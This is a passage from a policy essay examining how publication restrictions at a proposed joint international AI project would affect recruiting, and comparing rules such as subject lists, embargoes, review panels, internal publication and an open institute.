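Restricting publication would still make recruiting more expensive if every other employer were closed, because an open project could then recruit at lower salaries. Suppose all 1,000 candidates hold closed jobs at $400,000. About half of them would take an open job for $339,000, because $400,000 is 18% more than that. An open project could fill its 500 posts at that salary and save about $30 million a year compared with a closed one. Or it could pay $400,000 and choose from nearly all the candidates.

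The case where half of the candidates come from closed employers is probably more realistic. The project keeps all 500 of those and about 120 of the others, so it can fill its posts without raising pay. The 120 is probably a little high, because the researchers who mind secrecy least have had years to move to frontier labs, and those still at universities and open companies would probably want more extra pay than average to accept it. Most of the staff would then come from a few companies, though a joint project might want people from other backgrounds too.

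Frontier labs are also more closed about some subjects than others. A specialist in training large models at OpenAI or Anthropic already has little freedom to publish that work, and would need little or no extra pay to accept secrecy at a joint project. A safety researcher at Anthropic can publish much of her work. She would lose that freedom if the joint project kept safety results secret too, and she might be the person it most wanted to recruit. MAGIC's terms would be stricter than those of any of these companies, whose employees can't be imprisoned for a paper unless it reveals state secrets or breaks some other criminal law.

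Rivals can also change their rules faster than a joint project can. Apple dropped its ban within a couple of months of hiring a new research director, and DeepMind and Meta tightened their rules within a year or two. A project whose secrecy was written into a treaty might need every member's consent to relax it. If one large company let its researchers publish again, or if the start-ups that promise openness became serious competitors, the project would move from the bottom of the table towards the top before its members could agree on a change.

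A monopoly would not free a joint project from this problem. Hausenloy and colleagues want a worldwide ban on advanced AI development outside MAGIC, and members of the project Forethought proposes would agree to stop training frontier models elsewhere. But such a ban would remove the closed employers whose own secrecy makes a joint project's restrictions less of a drawback to candidates. A candidate's alternatives would be universities and companies that work with smaller models, many of which would let her publish. They would pay less and could not offer frontier work, so the project would still have a strong advantage in recruiting, but it would compete more directly with employers that allow publication than a closed laboratory does today.

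### Costs that a higher salary does not cover

The price a scientist puts on publishing in a survey should already include what a publication ban does to her career in an ordinary company. It probably doesn't include the cost of terms that few companies impose, such as the non-compete clause in MAGIC. Suppose a researcher earning $400,000 a year stays for four years and then may not work on similar AI for one. If she earns nothing in that year, she loses $100,000 for each year she was employed. That is 25% of her salary, more than the median price of publishing itself. Other work would reduce her loss, and if the project paid her to wait, it would bear the cost instead.

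A missing public record also matters more when the job is temporary. GCHQ and the American weapons laboratories could offer whole careers, and Clifford Cocks never needed to prove to another employer what he had done. The programmes in Petropoulos and colleagues' plan are designed to end after five to seven years. If a fifth of the staff in the example left each year, 100 people would be looking for work, many with a gap of several years in their publications. If the work was secret, their referees could describe it only in general terms. The ICLR results suggest that people who had joined straight from a doctorate would probably suffer most.

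If people who leave the project early have trouble finding good posts, later candidates will notice, and the project will have to pay more each year for recruits of the same quality or accept weaker ones. A calculation based on first-year salaries leaves out this effect, and no one has followed the careers of people who left closed AI laboratories closely enough to estimate its size.

Universities are harder still to persuade with money, because many of them refuse contracts that let a sponsor block publication. In the United States, part of the reason is legal. Export rules exempt "fundamental research", meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. A university can let a sponsor check drafts for the sponsor's confidential information and keep the exemption, but it may lose the exemption for that project if it lets the sponsor forbid publication. Explaining controlled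 technology to a foreign student, even in the same laboratory, can then count as an export, and the university may need a licence before the student can take part.

The Association of American Universities (AAU) and the Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), which represent American research universities, have surveyed what they call "troublesome clauses" in federal awards. Their 2003–04 survey counted 138 at about twenty universities, including limits on publication and on foreign staff, and a follow-up in 2007–08 found that the problem persisted. Universities negotiated changes to many of the clauses but also turned down some awards. The counts came from a small group of institutions and did not cover every contract they signed, so they can't be used to calculate how often universities refuse such terms. They do show that even a funder as large as the federal government has had trouble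 getting universities to accept them.

Dozens of German universities have adopted civil clauses, which commit them to research for peaceful purposes. A joint project that did classified work for defence ministries would have trouble borrowing their staff, even if it offered to let them publish.

There are ways round these refusals. MIT runs Lincoln Laboratory, which does classified work, separately from its teaching campus, and GCHQ and Bristol share mathematicians, who split their time between the two. Neither arrangement helps much with doctoral students or professors on a year's leave, many of whom could not have gone to CERN if its results had been secret. Suppose the project in the example hoped to fill 100 of its 500 posts with people on loan from universities. If the universities employing half of them refused its terms, it would lose 50 researchers unless it paid them enough to resign.

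The effect of restricted publication on recruiting depends on the project's design. The lower tier in the Centre for Future Generations' plan depends on university partners, so the project would be badly damaged if secrecy spread to that tier. An upper tier of permanent staff would be affected much less. MacAskill's project would contract with companies, so it might hardly be affected.

### Would mission, computing power and pay outweigh secrecy?

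Supporters of a joint project mostly expect it to attract researchers for reasons other than freedom to publish. Hausenloy and colleagues say MAGIC would attract the best people through its research, reputation, funding and exclusive resources. MacAskill thinks an international project would recruit better than a purely American one. Some of the best American researchers might be reluctant to work for a government project, and he expects that making the project international would help persuade them to join and to accept "arduous infosec measures". He evidently thinks that secrecy makes recruitment harder, but that a good cause can make up for it.

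Abecassis and colleagues make the most detailed argument about talent. They propose a partnership of countries other than the United States and China, and find that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from such countries or work in them now. They argue that the partnership could "call home" many of these researchers with high salaries, important questions and shared government control. They add that Meta had plenty of computing power and data but seemed to struggle because it had too few leading researchers, which implies that the quality of a fairly small group matters a great deal.

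The figure of 87 measures where people have ties, and a researcher who left Canada or France twenty years ago may not want to go back. It also comes from a list of people who became famous by publishing. They probably enjoyed it, and Sauermann and Roach's results suggest that successful academics want more pay than others to stop publishing. But a scientist with 100,000 citations has less to lose from a few years without publishing than a student with two papers. The scientist might care more about whether the project was worth doing. Both effects are plausible, and nobody has measured which is larger among these hundred people.

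The historical record mostly favors the supporters. Los Alamos, GCHQ and the frontier labs all hired capable people despite secrecy, and most of the researchers who left DeepMind went to companies that also hold back much of their work. A strong mission also makes secrecy easier to accept for people who think the secrets are dangerous, as some safety researchers do. A joint project with the best computers in the world, a purpose its staff believed in and salaries close to the companies' could surely find 500 people.

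The argument works only for a project that has something its rivals lack. MacAskill's project would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, which might matter more to a specialist in large models than publishing. MAGIC would have the only computers anywhere for such large training runs. EFAI has no such advantage. According to Élysée, its member countries plan to provide 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year, the output of about 11,400 processors running continuously. Jupiter, a single German supercomputer, has 24,000, according to Abecassis and colleagues. A researcher who wants the most computing power will go to a company, so EFAI needs another attraction, such as freedom to publish, which the largest companies now offer less of.

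Even with such advantages, a project would probably lose some of the candidates who want outsiders to use or check their results. It might manage without them if it only had to build a model as good as the leading company's. Their absence would matter more if the project also had to persuade other governments and the public that its model was safe, because they are the researchers most used to having outsiders check their work.

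## Which publication rules would protect secrets and still attract researchers?

A joint AI project could adopt publication rules that fall between CERN's openness and a weapons laboratory's secrecy. It could allow publication on some subjects but not others, delay papers for a fixed time, set a deadline for reviewers, let staff publish internally, or run an open institute beside a closed one. Employers have used some version of each rule, but their experience rarely shows how much the rule, rather than pay, equipment or mission, affected recruitment. None of the five works well for a safety paper that would also help people build more capable models.

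### Open safety research and closed capability research

The simplest rule decides by subject which papers can be published. A researcher who finds a way to detect deception in a model can post her paper when she finishes it, while a colleague who finds a cheaper way to train the model can write it up only for internal readers. She gets a public record, recognition from her peers, and outsiders who can check and use her result. Her colleague gets none of these, though he may not have had them at a frontier lab either. Anthropic's stated policy is close to this rule, and the company has hired quickly and lost few people, though its pay, shares and models could also explain that.

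In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a theoretical argument for treating the two kinds of work differently. He worried that open algorithms and code would tighten the race to build very advanced AI, because if everyone has the same methods, the leading developer can't slow down without losing its lead. He imagined that the work needed to control such a system takes six months after the rest of it is ready. A developer a year ahead can stop and do that work, but one only a month ahead will probably be overtaken by someone less careful. With more competitors, it is more likely that one of them will skip the work.

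Bostrom called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it did not spill over too far into other kinds of openness. Outside critics help more with safety than with ability because developers get less objective feedback on safety and can fool themselves about it more easily. Outsiders may also be more willing than a company's own staff to work on safety, since everyone benefits from it. Bostrom described his conclusions as tentative and gave no data for either reason.

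Bostrom also saw a weakness in promising openness only for the early years. A project could publish freely while advanced AI was far off and stop when it came close, as Sutskever expected OpenAI to do. But a promise that managers can withdraw does not commit them to sharing anything later. This is also a problem for recruitment, since a researcher who plans to stay ten years needs to know which publication rules will apply in year eight.

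Sorting papers by subject fails when people disagree about a paper's subject. An author has a reason to call her paper safety research, and a manager who dislikes its findings has a reason to call it something else.

### When a safety result makes models more able

Some papers belong in both categories. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training a system on people's judgements of which of two attempts was better. Several of them hoped the method would help AI systems do what people want, and it later became a standard step in turning language models into commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT. A reviewer in 2017 would have had to foresee those products to classify the paper correctly.

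The dispute has been sharpest over interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", components that help a language model recognise a pattern from earlier in a text and continue it. By 2023, two papers on making models more capable had cited this work as a core motivation, and their authors confirmed the influence.

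In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares of MIRI urged researchers to keep interpretability work closed once it could significantly advance capabilities. He guessed that the field had not reached that point and that closing it too early would stunt its growth. But he expected that if interpretability ever became good enough to matter, it would produce serious capability improvements before it made AI safe. He thought stopping the open publication of ordinary capability research was much more urgent. Once interpretability work did need to be closed, he favoured a network of people from different organisations who would share results freely among themselves and promise not to use them to build stronger models.

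Evidence from other fields suggests that such a network would work best if it were small. *How to Share "A Really Good Secret"* (Nelson, 2016) draws on 46 interviews and 58 oral histories about four techniques in biotechnology and digital audio, including the one behind MP3 files. Scientists in both universities and companies shared secrets with people they trusted, mostly in conversation or while working side by side in the laboratory. Trust did little to protect secrets in talks and papers, which reached strangers. A few dozen interpretability researchers who know each other might be able to run Soares's network. Several hundred new recruits from many countries would find it harder, and sharing work privately under a promise of secrecy would not give them a public record of it.

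One reader objected that Soares underestimated the downsides of secrecy. The reader wrote that much of interpretability consists of software tools, which improve when thousands of people use them and complain, though people tend to imagine the field advancing through one big insight. The reader would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if anyone could easily look inside a model. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought that choosing the right research mattered more than deciding whether to publish it. He argued that if publishing a result would do net harm, its author should probably have worked on something else. Stephen Casper, another researcher, similarly suggested that people should often avoid work that is too risky to publish.

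Deciding which subjects are off limits before research starts would suit recruits, because a researcher would find out before she spent two years on one. It would help less with unexpected findings. Someone who sets out to explain a model's errors may discover a way to train it at half the cost, when it is too late to choose another project.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) goes much further towards openness, calling for "extreme transparency", in which researchers register their plans in advance and release their data, testing software and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) at the outset. It treats secrecy as a hazard in itself because errors may survive if outsiders can't look for them. This is persuasive for studies of small or public models, but a joint project that released checkpoints of its best model would be giving the model away. The paper's comparison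 with clinical-trial registries suggests a compromise in which the project publishes its test plans but not the model, just as a registry shows what a company will test and how without giving competitors the drug. Even then, a project might have to keep some tests secret, as the UK AI Security Institute does.

Besides dangerous capabilities, a reviewer would have to consider whether a paper could aid censorship. *Position* (2026) warns that people could use alignment methods, which shape how a model behaves, for this purpose. It still opposes stopping the research, partly because models without safeguards make it easier for criminals to do harm. In a joint project, some of the governments that appointed the reviewers might want better censorship tools.

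The present evidence seems to favor publishing most interpretability work, because few spillovers have been documented and outside criticism is clearly valuable. But that evidence comes from a period when the field could explain little about large models. An explanation good enough to make a model safe would probably help people improve it too, so a sensible rule would have to allow for the case for publishing to weaken.

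For borderline papers, it helps to ask, as Nanda suggested, whether a result would directly help someone build a more capable model without improving anyone's understanding of models. A method that only detects a fault would usually pass, while a trick that makes training cheaper would not. Authors can also publish part of a result and withhold the rest. Herbert Heyneker, a scientist at the biotechnology company Genentech, said in an oral-history interview used by Nelson that he had presented the outline of a molecule at a conference but left out its DNA sequence because a competitor was in the audience. A safety researcher could similarly report that a safeguard had failed without explaining how to defeat it. She would get credit, but others could not fully check her result. Readers of scientific papers often can't tell a deliberate omission from a careless one, and they might not even know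 that something is missing, so the paper should state what it leaves out.

### NSDD-189 and the use of classification

Since 1985 the United States has had a rule for separating secret research from publishable research, though it covers only work that the federal government funds. President Reagan signed the directive, NSDD-189, when the government feared that the Soviet bloc was acquiring military technology from American laboratories. A National Academy of Sciences study had found that universities and open scientific communication contributed little to the problem. Agencies had nevertheless labeled some unclassified work "sensitive" to keep foreigners away from it, a practice the directive seemed designed to end, according to the Los Angeles Times' *President Orders Less Secrecy on Government Research Data*.

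The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) applies to fundamental research, the category that export rules exempt. Before awarding a grant or contract, an agency must decide whether to classify the work. Classified work follows the usual secrecy procedures, but the agency may not restrict how researchers conduct or report unclassified work, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

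The rule appeals to scientists because an official who wants secrecy has to use a formal procedure and can't simply ask for a quiet delay. A university that won't do secret work can turn down the money, and Physics Today, an American physicists' magazine, predicted in November 1985 that many would. But the rule has two weaknesses. Agencies must periodically review existing grants for possible classification, so a project can become secret after a student has started her thesis on it. And the exception for statutes lets agencies restrict unclassified research under export and arms laws. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, says academics were relieved at first but grew worried when they read the directive closely. Physics Today reported that Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, had pointed out the exception in a covering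 memorandum.

The directive is still formally in force. *DoD Affirms Policy on Open Research* (Aftergood, 2010) reports that in May 2010 Ashton Carter, then a senior Pentagon official, told the armed services that classification was the only permissible way to control fundamental research. Compliance has been uneven, as the universities' earlier surveys of "troublesome clauses" showed.

More recent controls mostly concern who does the research and with whom. The AAU notes that the defence act for 2025 bars Pentagon funding for universities that do fundamental research with institutions on a list of foreign entities, and the 2026 act extends such limits. The Pentagon's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* (January 2026) announces further protections against foreign influence and theft. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026)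 describes American research as open, but sets out plans for automated vetting of proposals, continuous monitoring of some projects and a ban on funding fundamental research at "high-risk entities". It also calls for agencies to roll back excessive classification. An American professor can therefore usually still publish her findings, but she has less freedom to choose her collaborators.

A joint AI project could copy the better half of this arrangement by listing its secret subjects before work starts and leaving everything else free to publish. The list would go out of date quickly in AI, so managers would need a way to add to it. To protect recruits, additions could apply only to new projects, except in an emergency. Member states would also have to agree not to apply their own export laws to the project's papers. Otherwise, a researcher could follow the project's rules and still break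 one country's law.

### A short embargo with a fixed end

Under a fixed six-month embargo, a researcher who deposits her finished paper on 1 March may release it on 1 September without asking permission. She still gets a public record, credit and outside readers, but six months late. The delay would matter little to a permanent employee but could hurt a doctoral student applying for jobs in the autumn. A dated deposit would let either of them show when she finished, although a rival who published in the meantime might still get most of the citations.

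An embargo protects a lead for a limited time. Suppose rivals need one month to copy a published method, and the project needs six months of safety work before it can use the method in a stronger model. A three-month embargo gives the project only four months, while a five-month embargo gives it the six it needs. The embargo doesn't help if a rival finds the method independently. It also doesn't suit a paper that explains how to disable a safeguard, because the paper will be just as dangerous when the embargo ends unless developers have fixed the fault.

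Nelson found that some companies delayed publication successfully. Genentech's scientists wanted to publish their work on tPA, a protein that dissolves blood clots. Bob Swanson, the chief executive, asked whether anyone else had cloned the gene, heard that nobody had, and suggested waiting. About three months later they heard a rumour of a rival. Swanson told the scientists to publish, and they were still first. The delay gave the company a head start, and the scientists still got the credit. But the arrangement depended on hearing the rumour in time and on Swanson keeping his word, and a recruit couldn't count on either.

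Swanson said patenting delayed Genentech's papers by only days or weeks, because its lawyers worked nights and weekends to meet the scientists' schedule. Arthur Riggs, a molecular biologist at the City of Hope medical centre, said he would have refused a contract with a biotechnology company if it had not let him publish once the patent applications were filed. These accounts come from successful people looking back on valuable inventions, and Nelson warns that the four techniques may be unusual. Still, they show that a firm could treat delay as its own problem and work to shorten it.

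An embargo is most likely to fail when its end date isn't firm. ITER's treaty allows a "reasonable" delay but doesn't define "reasonable", and DeepMind reportedly vetoed some papers in addition to its six-month embargo. A candidate should treat an embargo that managers can renew as a veto.

### A review panel with a deadline

When neither a subject list nor a delay can settle whether a paper should be published, the project could have a panel review it. The panel would have thirty days to approve the paper or object in writing, and an objection would have to identify the harmful passage and the kind of harm. If the panel missed the deadline, the author could publish. An author whose paper was approved would get everything ordinary publication offers, about a month late. If the panel objected, she would at least learn what she would have to remove.

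The automatic release is essential. In 1972 a federal appeals court said that the CIA should take no more than thirty days to review a former employee's manuscript. Long reviews continued, and in 2019 five former officials sued the government, partly over delays and vague standards. They lost on appeal in 2021. An author who stops waiting and publishes without approval risks losing her earnings, as Frank Snepp lost his. CERN's procedure for experimental papers is easier on authors, though its deadline covers only the managers' first reply.

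Even a good panel would often make mistakes. Suppose the project's staff write 200 safety papers a year, ten of which would seriously help someone build a dangerous model. If the panel blocks eight of those ten and wrongly blocks 10% of the 190 harmless papers, it blocks 27 papers, about 70% of them harmless, and lets two harmful ones through. A researcher who writes two harmless papers a year would have one blocked roughly every five years. Many candidates would probably accept that if they knew the figure, so the project could publish yearly counts of the papers it approved, changed and refused.

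The panel's voting rule would matter as much as its deadline. If ten member states each had an independent 5% chance of objecting to a doubtful paper, and any one of them could block it, the paper would fail about 40% of the time. Requiring a majority to block would stop the most nervous government from controlling everyone's papers. Some panel members should also be scientists from outside the project, since its managers would otherwise judge papers that criticise their own safeguards.

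A busy panel may send a stock objection just before the deadline or ask for small revisions that restart the clock, and an overworked one may let a dangerous paper through by default. Allowing appeals to a second group and limiting each paper to one restart would address the delays, but keeping dangerous papers from getting through would require enough reviewers.

### Internal publication with named credit

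Some papers will have to stay secret. The project could still send them to referees, print them in an internal journal under their authors' names, and let colleagues cite them. Authors would earn recognition from people who understand the work, and senior colleagues could vouch for them when they left. The American weapons laboratories and the NSA already run such systems, though an article with a secret title adds little to a CV.

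A joint project could do better by publishing a list of authors, dates and harmless titles. It could also help authors prove later that they were first by posting a hash of each paper. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the text, and it would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single word. If the project publishes the paper ten years later, anyone can check that the same text existed when the project posted the hash. Scientists used a cruder method before computers. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as a jumble of letters, which he explained two years later.

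Proving the date of a discovery won't necessarily bring credit for it, however, as Clifford Cocks's case shows. Internal publication does least for researchers who want outsiders to use or check their results. It is also a poor way to test safety claims, because the referees work for the same organisation and may share its optimism, the bias that Bostrom hoped outsiders would correct. Papers may stay internal because nobody has the job of releasing them. Reviewing each paper every two years, and releasing it unless someone renews the restriction in writing, would reduce that problem.

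### An open institute beside the closed one

The project could instead divide its staff, rather than its papers, between an open institute and a closed laboratory. Staff at the institute would have no access to the laboratory's secrets, so they could publish without review, as university researchers do. They would get all the usual benefits of publishing, and universities that refuse restricted contracts could work with them. The laboratory's staff would benefit only if they could move between the two.

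GCHQ's Heilbronn Institute for mathematicians is a small working example, and American weapons laboratories get part of the same effect from LDRD money. The chance to return to open science can also attract recruits. In an oral history used by Nelson, Ron Cape, a founder of the biotechnology company Cetus, said the company told recruits about academics who had joined biotechnology firms and returned a few years later to equally prestigious posts. He did not count how many people this pitch persuaded.

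For AI safety, the main difficulty is access to models. Many researchers join frontier labs to study the newest models, so an institute without those models might attract people who care about publishing but lose those who care more about the relevance of their work. If the institute has the newest models, its papers may reveal how they work and so need review. One compromise would let staff question a model and publish how it behaves, but not see its weights or training methods. That would allow many tests for dangerous behaviour but not interpretability research, which requires access to the model's internals.

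Transfers also cause trouble, because when a researcher moves from the closed side, nobody can easily tell whether an idea in her next paper came from secret work. The project would have to review her papers for a year or two, or ask her to avoid certain subjects. Without a time limit, candidates might reasonably fear that a few years in the closed laboratory would restrict them for the rest of their careers.
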